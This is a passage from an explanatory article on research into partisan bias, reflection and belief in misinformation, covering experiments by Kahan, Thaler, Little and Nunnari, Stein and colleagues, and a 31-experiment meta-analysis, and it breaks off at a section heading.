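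The experiment also recorded only which answer people chose. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate partisans stopped early when they liked the quick answer, but didn't observe anyone doing so. A participant might instead have done the arithmetic, found a result that contradicted everything she had heard about guns, and decided she must have made a mistake.

One unexpected result suggests that beliefs about guns affected participants' answers. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work. Such an expectation can change people's answers even if they don't want a particular result to be true, and critics argue that the partisan differences may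 also reflect expectations rather than motivation.

In the experiment, highly numerate partisans made fewer mistakes than less numerate ones, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own side. Averaged over the four rows of the table, the chance of a right answer rises from 39% for low-numeracy people to 56% for high-numeracy ones.

Signal detection theory can also describe this result if we treat "the ban reduces crime" as a claim to accept or reject. The claim is congenial for liberals and uncongenial for conservatives. The percentages in the table imply that the two sides' acceptance thresholds differed by about 0.7 at low numeracy and 1.3 at high numeracy. Truth sensitivity also rose with numeracy. These figures are rough because each person answered only one question and the thresholds belong to groups, but they match the invented reader described earlier, whose better judgement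 came with a larger partisan bias.

This helps to explain how Kahan and Pennycook and Rand could reach such different conclusions. Pennycook and Rand relied on how often people believed congenial falsehoods. The equivalent in the gun experiment is how often partisans got uncongenial problems wrong, because each wrong answer meant accepting a false conclusion that favoured their side. High-numeracy conservatives did so about as often as low-numeracy ones (80% against 81%), and high-numeracy liberals did so somewhat less often than low-numeracy ones (54% against 65%). Kahan's data therefore show that skilled reasoners did better mainly when the correct answer favoured their side, but not that they believed more congenial falsehoods.

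The headline results are still a problem for Kahan's explanation. If reflective people think hard only when their first impression is unwelcome, they should have no particular advantage with false headlines that suit their politics, because their first impression of these is welcome. Yet in Pennycook and Rand's larger study, their advantage was nearly as large with these headlines as with ones that went against their politics. Perhaps a wild story about a politician is so easy to doubt that even readers who like it do so, whereas nobody can tell that their first impression of the gun data is wrong without doing the arithmetic.

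### Wanting to be right and wanting to belong

In 2018, Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed an identity-based model of political belief, in which people value both accuracy and what their party gives them, such as a sense of belonging. According to the model, people who value belonging more than accuracy are likely to believe what suits their party, even if it is false.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), citing Van Bavel and Pereira, argue in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that a person can feel both motives strongly, or neither. A scientist who is active in a party might care a great deal about getting the facts right and just as much about being loyal, while someone with no interest in politics might not care about either when reading a headline on the budget. Other researchers treat the motives as two ends of one scale, so that the more a person wants a particular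 answer, the less she cares about accuracy.

If people weigh accuracy against loyalty to their side, researchers can try to reduce partisan bias by making accuracy matter more or loyalty matter less. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which payments for correct answers, reminders about accuracy and feedback about bias all reduced motivated reasoning to some extent. Kahan and colleagues prefer to make loyalty matter less, by keeping factual questions from becoming signs of group membership. They don't expect better science education to end partisan disputes over facts, because the people who understand science best are also the best equipped to defend their side.

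### What researchers still disagree about

Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is real and that researchers have demonstrated its basic effect many times, but they find that three basic questions about it remain open.

Researchers disagree about what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda allowed for any wish, including the wish to keep enjoying coffee. Others think a wish distorts reasoning only when it involves a person's identity, so a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of who she is. In politics, researchers are unsure whether to measure someone's party, her broader values or her opinion on the particular issue. These can conflict, as they do for a conservative who supports strict climate policies. A study that sorts people by party would wrongly record her as resisting evidence that she welcomes.

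It is also unclear how motivation would affect people's thinking. It might change how they think, for example by leading them to apply a stricter statistical standard to a study they dislike than to one they like, which is close to Kunda's view. It might instead change how much they think, so that they accept welcome news quickly and examine unwelcome news at length. Kahan mainly explains the gun experiment this way. Both could be true, and few experiments can distinguish between them.

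The hardest problem is still the one that Kunda's critics raised, because partisans usually already believe what they would like to be true.

The evidence on reflection is also unsettled. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which better reasoning was associated with less motivated reasoning and others in which people used their reasoning skills to defend views they already held. Some recent studies found no stable differences between people in motivated reasoning, including between those who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't.

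### Predictions of the two claims

If the weaker claim is right, partisan bias should appear at every level of CRT score. It should be larger for people who care more about their party and for topics that have become tests of loyalty. It should shrink when people have something to gain from being right, and when the evidence is too clear for them to justify the answer they want, as with the quiz player's perfect score.

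Motivated reflection adds that the bias should grow with CRT scores, and that making people think longer should increase it.

Kahan's version of motivated reflection makes a narrower prediction. If reflective partisans think hard only when their first impression is unwelcome, they should do better than other people mainly on two kinds of claim: true ones that favour their side but look false, and false ones that favour the other side but look true. They should have little or no advantage when the first impression is both wrong and welcome. To test this, researchers need misleading claims that people can judge correctly only with some effort, because skill makes little difference on easy ones.

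## The case for different prior knowledge, and tests of it

Democrats and Republicans follow different news, so they often hold different beliefs about politicians, crime or immigration before they see a headline on the subject. Some researchers think these earlier beliefs explain most of the partisan gap, because a headline seems more plausible to the side that has already read things consistent with it.

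To show that this can happen without any motive, researchers use Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. They call someone who follows the rule a Bayesian.

### How honest readers end up disagreeing

Suppose a news source that is right 70% of the time reports that a Republican senator took a bribe. One reader, a Democrat, has seen several stories about the senator's finances and already thought there was an 80% chance that the senator was guilty. Another reader, a Republican, follows outlets that never ran those stories and put the chance at 20%. Neither reader cares whether the senator is guilty.

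Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The part in brackets is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, for both readers. The Democrat starts with odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and ends with odds of 9.33, which is a probability of 0.90. The Republican starts with odds of 0.25 and ends with odds of 0.58, a probability of 0.37. Both have become more confident that the senator took a bribe, and by the right amount. But if a researcher asks them whether the report is true or false, the Democrat will answer "true" and the Republican "false".

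This kind of disagreement should shrink as the two readers see more of the same evidence. After three independent reports from equally reliable sources, the Democrat would be at 0.98 and the Republican at 0.76, so both would answer "true". If they keep reading different outlets, they may never reach the same answer.

An honest reader can also show partisan bias as signal detection theory measures it. To get as many answers right as possible, she should call a headline true whenever she thinks it is more likely to be true than false. If she expects a share p of one side's headlines to be true, her best acceptance threshold for that side is

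c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she expects half of the headlines to be true, c is 0, and the fewer true ones she expects, the higher it goes.

A small difference in expectations could produce the partisan bias. In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, the average d′ was 0.52, and the average thresholds were roughly 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones. By the formula, a reader would choose those thresholds if she expected 49% of congenial headlines and 41% of uncongenial ones to be true. That gap of eight percentage points would be enough to produce all of the partisan bias in the study. Such a small gap would have this effect because participants could barely tell true headlines from false ones, and someone who learns little from a headline has to rely on what she thought before.

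### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

A third reader, also a Democrat, has read nothing about the senator and gives the claim a 50% chance, but she would love it to be true. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoning as Bayes' rule with one more factor, as if the wish were an extra piece of evidence. If her wish multiplies the odds by 4, her odds go from 1 to 1 × 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 0.90. A researcher who sees only her answer can't distinguish her from the Democrat who had no motive.

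Asking people what they believe before they see the report doesn't solve the problem. If the reader's wish affected how she judged earlier stories, she will already say 80%, and from then on she may follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that people who believe something because they want it to be true respond to new information in much the same way as people who believe it because of what they know. They add that researchers can't say whether someone has changed her mind by the right amount without knowing how she interpreted the information.

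Trust in a source is a good example. Suppose the two honest readers think the source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. After the report about the senator, the Democrat should think there is a 60% chance that the source is good, and the Republican a 34% chance. He trusts it less because it has reported something he has reason to doubt. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though they seem to be judging the source by whether it flatters their side.

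Many well-known experiments on political reasoning found that partisans rate arguments for their own side as stronger, or trust sources that agree with them, but honest readers with different prior beliefs would do the same. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experimental designs often undermine causal conclusions. Even when researchers randomly assign the evidence people see, Republicans and Democrats differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. Kahan's gun-control experiment also has this weakness.

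If honest and motivated readers give the same answers, those answers can't show whether people are honest or biased. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test requires the experimenter to change people's motives directly. Merola thought nobody had yet done so cleanly.

### Random teams

One way to test the role of prior knowledge is to give people a new loyalty unrelated to what they already know. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults recruited online.

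The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which over 600 Americans took a sham personality test. The researchers randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece.

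Teams were assigned at random, so members of Team Spain had no reason to know more about Spain, or to think better of it, than members of Team Greece. If partisan bias came only from different knowledge, the two teams should have had the same thresholds. Instead, people had a lower threshold for statements that favoured their own team than for those that favoured the other.

The result is hard to explain by prior knowledge. It is striking that the loyalty had any effect, since few people can have cared much about a team they had joined minutes earlier. Some may have been playing along, because they guessed what the researchers were looking for or enjoyed cheering for Spain. That would still be a motive, but it would affect their answers rather than their beliefs.

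*Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information*, a preprint reporting three experiments with 1,459 people, provides similar evidence about trust. Participants were more likely to believe a statement if a member of their own, arbitrarily assigned group endorsed it. In one experiment, the researchers also made some participants feel socially excluded. These participants became less willing to believe statements endorsed by the other group, while their belief in their own group's statements didn't fall in the same way. Because exclusion gives people a reason to want to belong but no information about who is reliable, this experiment comes closer than most to changing the motive alone.

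Experiments with random teams show that motivation can cause partisan bias, but they can't show how much of the bias between real parties it causes. Members of Team Spain have no history with their team, no friends in it and nothing to lose by letting it down, so a real party probably creates a much stronger motive. Real partisans have also spent years reading different news, an influence the experiment deliberately removes. Even if the bias between teams were a third as large as the bias between parties, we couldn't conclude that motivation causes a third of the bias between parties.

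### Messages that contain no information

Thaler tested real partisans without assuming that they started with the same beliefs. He adjusted the evidence to each person's beliefs, so that someone who followed Bayes' rule would learn nothing from it.

Participants first answered a factual question with a number. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, before Barack Obama became president, which was 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants had to give a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. (The right answer was 53.)

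Next they read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source it was, and had to say how likely it was to be True News, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and reads that the answer is greater than 60. By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the rate was above 60, in which case True News would send this message, and a 50% chance that it was below 60, in which case Fake News would. Each source is equally likely to send the message, so the part of Bayes' rule in brackets is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and her opinion of the source should not change. The same is true of a Democrat who guesses 45, because each person's guess already reflects what they know, however much that differs from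 what others know.

The design also deals with some mistakes that have nothing to do with wishes. For example, people often react too weakly to evidence, which made earlier experiments hard to interpret. Several found that people learn more from good news than from bad news, and several others did not. The evidence in this design is uninformative, so giving it too little weight makes no difference.

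Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. He left out most of the answers from the rest because these people favoured neither party. The experiment covered nine political topics, including refugees and crime, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws.

On average, participants thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News when it suited their party than when it didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap was clearly above zero for eight of the nine topics, and it was wider among strong partisans. Thaler found that, compared with messages on neutral topics such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted congenial political messages about 4 points more and uncongenial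 ones about 5 points less. A repeat of the experiment a year later, with new participants and a plan registered in advance, confirmed the main results.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics. This makes sense if their first guesses leaned towards what they wanted to believe. For example, a Republican who guesses 60 for the murder rate under Obama has guessed too high. The true message is therefore that the rate was lower, and the false message is that crime under Obama was even worse than she thought.

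The main weakness of the design is that it depends on people reporting their median correctly. If a Republican guesses 60 without much thought, then decides on reflection that 65 is more likely, she has an honest reason to believe a message saying "greater than 60". Thaler accepts that first guesses that understate people's real partisan beliefs could produce his result. If such errors were common, we might expect people to think longer about messages they liked, but they spent almost the same time on both kinds (14.6 and 14.8 seconds).

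A bias of 9 points may be large enough to matter. Average trust in political messages was 57%, so the gap is roughly that between 62% and 53%, and the odds are about 1.45 times as high for a congenial message as for an uncongenial one. In the headline study by Hubeny and colleagues, the corresponding odds ratio is about 1.4 (49% versus 41%). A motive as strong as the one Thaler measured could therefore produce all of that study's partisan bias, but so could a small difference in expectations, so the cause of the bias can't be inferred from its size. The close match between the two ratios is probably a coincidence, because the tasks and participants were different.

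### Changing the order of the evidence

Thaler's messages are unrealistic, because no source in ordinary life tells readers that the truth is above their private guess. Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, and Salvatore Nunnari, an economist at Bocconi University, wanted a test that would work with realistic political information.

They used the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. If an endorsement doubles the odds that a policy is good and an argument triples them, together they multiply the odds by six, whichever comes first. But once a motivated reader knows that her party supports a policy, she may dismiss arguments against it that she would have taken seriously a minute earlier. Her party's endorsement should then have a bigger effect if she sees it before the arguments than after them.

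In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They varied which party's supporters they showed participants, and whether these endorsements came before or after reasons for and against each proposition.

Participants showed all the behaviours that people usually take as signs of partisan motivation. They found reasons more persuasive when these fitted their earlier opinion, and an endorsement from their own party changed their voting intention more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first, and participants did not remember the reasons that agreed with it any better. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial difference. Little and Nunnari point out that someone who sincerely thinks her party tends to support better policies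 would respond the same way.

In the second experiment, they left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. This time the order mattered. Those arguing in favour were more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition, by about 7% among people who learned their side only after reading the information and by nearly 12% among people who knew it from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than most researchers believe, and arises mainly when people are arguing.

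This seems to contradict Thaler, who found a bias among people who weren't arguing with anyone. The topics may explain some of the difference. Thaler chose questions on which the parties have well-known positions, whereas Little and Nunnari chose propositions that divided each party internally, which Kahan's theory says give people little reason to protect their identity. The order test also detects only one kind of motivated reasoning, in which a wish changes how people process the information that follows. If a wish affects the final answer equally no matter when the endorsement appears, the test won't detect it. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that a party label doesn't automatically distort how people read arguments, but weaker evidence about topics that have become tests of party loyalty.

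### Paying for correct answers

Partisans may also give an answer they don't believe because it suits their party, perhaps to show support for it or to annoy the other side. This is called expressive responding. A Democrat who ticks "true" next to a damaging story about Trump may only mean that she dislikes him. Researchers would then count her answer as partisan bias even though she didn't believe the story.

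If people are pretending, paying them for correct answers should make them stop. Several teams have tried this, including Rathje and colleagues in 2023. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that payments have consistently reduced partisan disagreement, though by amounts that vary greatly between studies. They suspected that payments work best for claims that people have already seen checked or discussed, because participants who know the truth can easily switch to it, while those who see an unfamiliar claim have no better answer to give.

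Stein and colleagues therefore wrote 20 short messages about findings from academic journals that few people outside the field would know, and changed half of them to contradict the findings. Participants, who were all liberals or conservatives, had to share each message they believed and discard the rest. In the first experiment, with 350 people, half received a flat fee, and the others could also gain 10 cents for each correct decision and lose as much for each wrong one. In the second, with 402 people, the gain or loss was $1.50.

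The table shows the percentage of messages that participants judged true. The partisan bias and truth sensitivity in the last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to these percentages, so they describe groups and not individuals.

| | 10 cents: unpaid group | 10 cents: paid group | $1.50: unpaid group | $1.50: paid group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 68.1% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
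| Uncongenial, true | 40.0% | 46.5% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Congenial, false | 52.1% | 41.8% | 51.2% | 44.8% |
| Uncongenial, false | 26.2% | 25.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Partisan bias | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third in the first experiment and a fifth in the second, even though the stakes were 15 times higher in the second. Stein and colleagues estimate that the remaining bias cost the better-paid participants an average of $7.20 each, or 57% of their bonus. People who were only pretending would presumably have stopped in order to earn that money.

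Participants might still have been unsure about most messages and guessed according to their politics. To test this, the researchers ran a third experiment with 592 people, in which calling a message false never gained or lost any money. In one group, calling a message true earned 50 cents if it was true and cost $1.50 if it was false, so participants could expect to gain from it only if they were more than 75% sure. If people had been guessing according to their politics, most of the partisan gap should have disappeared in this group, because unsure participants could choose "false" without risking money. The gap shrank by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones, but enough remained that Stein and colleagues concluded many participants were confident in their partisan answers.

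Thaler also paid for accuracy, but his payments do less to rule out pretence than they seem to. Under his scoring rule, someone who thinks a message is equally likely to come from either source expects 75 points if she says so, and 74 if she says there is a 60% chance that it is True News. Taking her party's side would therefore cost her one point, worth a tiny fraction of a $10 bonus. His better evidence comes from the half of the sample who could revise their first guess after reading the message. Someone who wanted to state her party's view would already have done so in her first guess, and would have no reason to go further. But people were more likely to follow a message when it moved their guess in their party's direction. This makes pretence a less natural explanation, though a participant could still have shifted her first guess slightly towards her party's view and then shifted it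 further when she revised it.

Payment may shrink the gap for reasons other than reducing pretence. Truth sensitivity also rose with payment in Stein and colleagues' first two experiments, so some participants may have thought more carefully, and the researchers can't completely rule out that some looked up the answers. Payment might also have strengthened a real wish to be right, which on Kunda's account would reduce wishful thinking.

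The part that remains is probably sincere, but it could come from either prior knowledge or motivated reasoning. Someone who has never heard of a finding about immigration can honestly judge it by what she has read about immigration before. A motivated reasoner in Kunda's sense doesn't notice that her search for reasons was one-sided, and would be just as willing to bet on her conclusion. Stein and colleagues count both as honest partisans.

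## How much error reflection and partisanship each account for

Whatever causes the partisan gap, researchers can ask how many of people's mistakes come from it and how many from too little reflection. Some studies conclude that reflection matters most and others that partisanship does, but they often measure different things.

### Thirty-one experiments in one analysis

The largest comparison is the 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues. They collected the raw data from earlier studies, rather than combining published results as most meta-analyses do, which let them analyse every judgement in a single model. Their search returned 4,666 results, but only 21 articles, covering 31 experiments, met their criteria and had usable data. The analysis classifies every participant as a Democrat or a Republican.

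The model estimates how truth sensitivity and the tendency to answer "true" vary with each characteristic when the others stay the same. The last column has the opposite sign to the acceptance threshold c, so a value of −0.19 means the threshold is 0.19 higher. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the model.

| | Effect on truth sensitivity | Effect on answering "true" |
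|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| More congenial headline | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Older | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| More educated | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Republican, not Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) |

People with high CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones and more inclined to call any headline false. Democrats and Republicans were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, to about the same degree.

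People were not clearly better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their politics. In the pooled data, the advantage Pennycook and Rand found for such congenial headlines is small and may not exist.

### Reading the coefficients

Reflection and congeniality shift the chance of accepting a headline by about the same amount. Their figures in the table, 0.66 for reflection and 0.29 for congeniality, can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. Increasing truth sensitivity by 0.66 moves each bell curve's peak only 0.33 away from the midpoint between the two peaks, while changing the threshold by 0.29 moves the cut-off by the full 0.29.

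The coefficients also depend on the units. Sultan and colleagues divided CRT scores and congeniality by two standard deviations, so each coefficient compares values one standard deviation above and below the average. The next table shows percentages calculated from these coefficients for an otherwise average person and headline, with equal numbers of true and false headlines.

| | False headlines accepted | True headlines accepted | Errors |
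|---|---|---|---|
| Low CRT score | 36% | 69% | 33% |
| High CRT score | 19% | 74% | 23% |
| Uncongenial headline | 23% | 65% | 29% |
| Congenial headline | 31% | 77% | 27% |

People who score high on reflection tests make about a third fewer errors than low scorers, mostly because they believe fewer false headlines. Whether a headline fits people's politics affects whether they believe it, but doesn't much change the number of errors they make.

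The table probably understates the difference between the two parties' headlines. Sultan and colleagues placed each headline on a seven-step scale from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial. The experiments included headlines about health and COVID-19, many of which may have fallen near the middle. If the standard deviation was 1.5 steps, for example, two standard deviations would cover only half of the scale, and the effect across the whole scale would be about 0.58 instead of 0.29. That would be close to the average partisan bias of 0.66 that Hubeny and colleagues found with strictly partisan headlines.

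Some of the data are also missing or approximate. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT, so Sultan and colleagues gave their participants the average score, and these people therefore add no information about the effect of reflection. Sixteen experiments had no ratings of the headlines' political lean, so the team had GPT-4 rate every headline after checking that its ratings matched 88% of the existing ones. Any headlines it misclassified would make congeniality look less important than it is.

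Familiarity had a larger effect than either. In the six experiments that asked about it, people were much more likely to believe a headline they said they recognised (1.03, on the same scale as the 0.29 for congeniality), but no better at telling whether it was true. Sultan and colleagues note that people may see more news that suits their politics, so part or all of the congeniality effect could be due to familiarity. This would fit the view that partisans differ mainly in what they have read. But people may also be more likely to say they recognise a headline when they already believe it.

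### Who believes false headlines

Another way to compare the explanations is to see which characteristics distinguish people who believe many false headlines from people who believe few. Hubeny and colleagues did this in their study of political headlines, with 274 people, and in their study of COVID-19 vaccines, with 222. They used each person's truth sensitivity, general acceptance threshold and partisan bias to predict how many false claims that person would accept. (In the vaccine study, "partisan" bias means favouring claims that fit one's attitude to the vaccines.)

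Hubeny and colleagues split the headlines into odd- and even-numbered halves. They calculated the three measures from one half and used them to predict how many false headlines people would accept in the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the analysis. Using the same headlines for both steps would have been circular, because the formulas for all three measures include the number of false claims a person accepts. Someone who happened to accept an extra false headline would automatically get a lower truth sensitivity.

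The table shows the regression weights. A weight of −.30 means that, other things equal, people who score one standard deviation higher on that measure are 0.30 standard deviations lower in their acceptance of false claims. The first number in each cell comes from using the even-numbered headlines to predict responses to the odd-numbered ones, and the second comes from the reverse.

| | Politics, congenial false claims | Politics, uncongenial false claims | Vaccines, congenial false claims | Vaccines, uncongenial false claims |
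|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth sensitivity | −.27, −.14 | −.19, −.32 | −.30, −.58 | −.42, −.04 |
| Acceptance threshold | −.67, −.49 | −.55, −.64 | −.15, −.20 | −.24, −.20 |
| Partisan bias | .14, .37 | −.52, −.35 | .54, .23 | −.62, −.48 |

All the weights except −.04 are statistically distinguishable from zero, so all three characteristics seem to matter. But some weights change a lot when the halves are swapped, so small differences between them are a poor basis for ranking the characteristics.

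In the political study, the best predictor was the general threshold, which neither camp in the dispute says much about. Some people believed far fewer headlines than others, whichever side the headlines favoured. In the vaccine study, the threshold mattered much less. A likely reason is that people's thresholds varied only half as much there (a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.50), so they could explain less of the difference between people. Regression weights therefore depend partly on the sample, and also on how well the researchers measured each characteristic. In the political study, the threshold was the most reliable of the three measures and truth sensitivity the least, which would make truth sensitivity look less important than it is.

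### From truth sensitivity back to reflection

Truth sensitivity isn't the same as reflection, since someone who follows the news can judge headlines well even if she rarely stops to check her first answer. Hubeny and colleagues found that CRT scores correlated with truth sensitivity at .30 in the political study and .32 in the vaccine study, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in truth sensitivity between people. Noise in both measures weakens the correlation. The standard correction, using the reported reliabilities, raises the .30 to about .41, or 17% of the variation.

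Even that may not all be due to checking one's first answer. Truth sensitivity was also higher among people who said they were willing to consider evidence against their own views, and lower among those who believed in conspiracy theories or found randomly generated sentences profound. A further analysis suggested that these traits and the CRT mostly reflect a single disposition, which the researchers call reflective open-mindedness.

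They were much less successful at explaining partisan bias. They expected 10 of their 15 personality and thinking measures to be related to it. Some, such as the need to belong, came from the motivational account, and others, such as the tendency to form opinions about everything, came from the idea that partisans have stronger prior beliefs. None was reliably related to partisan bias across the two studies. Researchers still can't say what kind of person is likely to have this bias, though that doesn't mean it is unimportant.

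The next table uses the averages and standard deviations from the political study to estimate how each characteristic affects the number of errors. Each row after the first changes one characteristic by one standard deviation and keeps the rest at the average. The row for CRT scores assumes that they affect errors only through truth sensitivity, with which they correlate at .30. The percentages come from the signal detection formulas, not from counts of participants' answers.

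| | Congenial false accepted | Uncongenial false accepted | All false accepted | Errors on all headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 38% | 17% | 27% | 41% |
| Higher CRT score | 35% | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Higher truth sensitivity | 29% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| Higher acceptance threshold | 21% | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| Lower partisan bias | 25% | 27% | 26% | 40% |

In the last row, partisan bias has almost disappeared, yet the person makes nearly as many errors as before, though different ones. The average participant believes more than twice as many false headlines that favour her own side as ones that favour the other, while someone with almost no bias believes about as many of each. A higher threshold prevents about half of the false beliefs, but the person then rejects so many true headlines that she makes more errors in total.

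Partisan bias has little effect on the total because the test has equal numbers of headlines favouring each side. In such a test, the average participant's bias raises the share of false headlines she believes from 26% to 27%. If four out of five headlines favoured her side, as they might in the feed of someone who mostly follows people she agrees with, the same bias would raise it from 26% to 34%. She would also believe more of the true headlines, but researchers concerned mainly with the spread of false beliefs have good reason to worry about partisan bias even if it hardly affects test scores.

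### Studies in which partisanship dominates

Gawronski and colleagues went further in 2023, concluding that partisan bias predicts susceptibility to misinformation more strongly and reliably than truth sensitivity does. They ran four experiments with a total of 2,423 people and used the same odd-even method, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. When they pooled the people who had judged whether headlines were true, partisan bias predicted belief in congenial falsehoods with weights of .38 and .44, compared with −.07 and −.02 for truth sensitivity.

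For uncongenial falsehoods, however, the weights for partisan bias were −.40 and −.34. Across a balanced set of headlines, the effects on congenial and uncongenial falsehoods largely cancel out, so partisan bias is a good predictor of which falsehoods someone believes but a poor predictor of how many they believe.

The analysis also left out the general threshold. People who are more willing to accept headlines believe more false ones. If they also tend to have higher truth sensitivity scores, leaving out the threshold makes truth sensitivity seem less protective than it is. This may partly explain why truth sensitivity had clearly larger weights when Hubeny and colleagues, who include Gawronski, added the threshold two years later. Gawronski and colleagues also compared partisan bias with truth sensitivity, not with the CRT, so their result doesn't directly show how partisanship compares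 with reflection.

Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, instead compared two properties of headlines. They found that whether a headline suited people's politics affected their belief in it more than whether it was true. But if the false headlines in a study are very plausible, whether a headline is true will have little effect on belief, and politics will seem dominant even if people are only slightly partisan.

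The largest partisan effect comes from outside the United States. For *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Agustín Perez Santangelo and Guillermo Solovey recruited 1,353 Argentinians who would vote for one of the country's two main coalitions. Each judged 30 statements by politicians, shown with the politician's name, position and photograph. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado rated 15 of the statements true and 15 false. A separate group of 1,210 people rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters.

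Congeniality strongly raised belief in the statements (a coefficient of about 0.66) and slightly raised truth sensitivity (about 0.08). Both numbers are effects of congeniality, so comparing them doesn't show how partisanship compares with reflection. The effect of CRT scores, which measure reflection, on truth sensitivity was 0.016 and not reliably different from zero.

### Why the sizes are hard to compare

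The number 0.66 appears in three of these studies with different meanings. In the study by Sultan and colleagues, it is the difference in truth sensitivity between people with high and low CRT scores. In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, it is the average gap between a person's thresholds for the two sides. In the Argentine study, it is how much the threshold falls when a statement becomes one standard deviation more congenial.

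Halving the coefficients from Sultan and colleagues makes the American and Argentine results easier to compare, because both sets then describe a change of one standard deviation.

| Effect of one standard deviation | 31 American experiments | Argentine study |
|---|---|---|
| CRT score on truth sensitivity | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Congeniality on acceptance threshold | −0.15 | −0.66 |
| Congeniality on truth sensitivity | 0.05 | 0.08 |

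The two sets of results differ sharply on reflection and partisanship. Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured reflection. Perez Santangelo and Solovey mistakenly gave participants a three-question CRT instead of the six-question version they had planned, and the shorter test separates people less finely. Unlike Sultan and colleagues, they also controlled for skill with numbers. If part of the CRT's usual link with truth sensitivity comes from general ability, this control would remove that part. The participants also differed. The Argentinians were 58 on average, and the researchers had advertised in the comment sections of news sites to attract people with strong political views.

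The claims themselves may matter even more. People can see at once from a politician's name and photograph which side a statement comes from, and politicians' false statements usually sound more plausible than many of the false headlines in the American experiments.

Study design also affects the result. Gawronski and colleagues kept only headlines that both liberals and conservatives rated as clearly favouring one party. A test of partisan bias needs partisan headlines, but strongly partisan ones tend to increase the bias. The researchers also dropped true headlines that seemed too widely known, since a test of judgement shouldn't just measure memory, but leaving these out tends to reduce truth sensitivity. They removed source names too, so that people had to judge the claim itself. Sultan and colleagues found that truth sensitivity was 0.44 higher when experiments showed the source. It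 was also 0.60 higher among Mechanical Turk workers than among people recruited through Lucid, another online platform, a difference almost as large as the one between high and low CRT scores.

These choices give each study a different baseline. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people who judged whether headlines were true had an average truth sensitivity of about 0.56 and partisan bias of 0.80. Average truth sensitivity in the meta-analysis was 1.19. Reflection is more likely to help when a careful reader can spot signs that a claim is false, and partisanship has more influence when readers can easily see which side a claim favours but not whether it is true. None of these studies used a sample of the headlines people actually read, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of everyday errors comes from either cause.

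## Whether reflective people show more partisan bias

Motivated reflection predicts a wider gap between how reflective people judge congenial and uncongenial claims, whereas Pennycook and Rand's account suggests a narrower one. To test this, researchers have to measure the gap at different levels of skill and compare the results. Statisticians call this testing for an interaction, because the effect of whether a claim suits someone's politics may depend on how reflective or numerate she is. The comparison takes a lot of data because each gap has a margin of error.

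### Repeating the gun-control experiment

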